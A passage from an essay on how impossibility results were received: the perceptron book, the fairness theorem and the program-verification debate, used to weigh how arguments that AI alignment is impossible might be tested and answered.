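A network with a second layer handles this easily, because one unit can detect that at least one switch is on and another can detect that both are. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile", but they had no theorem to support that judgement. Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end.

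In a 1996 article, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming explicit rules. Its supporters were establishing their own institutions and claim to funding, and the belief that neural networks had failed helped to justify both. Researchers closer to the subject disagreed about what the results implied. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people also rewrote the official history. The book's influence is hard to measure, because slow computers and the lack of a good way to train several layers would have held the field back anyway. But the case shows that people can treat a correct proof about one kind of machine as a reason to abandon many others.

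### How far the comparison with alignment holds

Several things helped the fairness result gain acceptance. Anyone can check it with a small table of whole numbers. It appeared during a public row between ProPublica and Northpointe, and explained how both could be right. The two sides disagreed about which rate mattered most, but could calculate each rate from the same records. Developers could also accept the theorem and continue working, as long as they chose which rates to equalise.

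A short proof alone offers less protection against misreading. The argument about two switches is even shorter than Chouldechova's, and people still thought it applied to neural networks in general. Critics risk the same mistake when they use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ever know that an AI system is safe.

Fetzer got many replies even though he had no new theorem and defined verification differently from his opponents. Both sides read the same magazine, its editor was willing to print angry letters, and a great deal of research money was at stake. But until Barwise and others distinguished the model from the machine, many of the replies addressed a claim that the other side denied making. Shared definitions seem to have mattered more for getting useful replies than for getting replies at all. The attention didn't last, and the blogger egdaylight, who studies the history of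 computing, complains that computer scientists have mostly ignored Fetzer and MacKenzie, or ridiculed Fetzer.

These cases are all famous, so they are a poor sample. An impossibility claim that everyone ignored leaves little for historians to study, so other claims with a short proof and a topical example may have received no response.

Of the alignment arguments, Santos-Grueiro's most resembles the fairness theorem. It has explicit conditions, it bears on the current dispute over why newer models did better in replays of the July incident, and researchers can measure some of what it depends on. Landry's argument has none of these advantages, even setting aside how he presented it. Spizzirri's is easier to follow but offers nothing that both sides could measure.

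Fairness researchers can wait two years and count who was arrested again. Arrests are an imperfect record of who committed crimes, but both sides can use the same numbers. Nobody has an equivalent count for "aligned with human values". Verification researchers could also answer the pessimists by building a compiler and inviting others to break it, because a mistake would have produced some faulty programs and they could have tried again. The same approach would work for the hospital's drug-ordering software, with a pharmacist checking the orders, but not for the system Yudkowsky worries about, which allows no second attempt.
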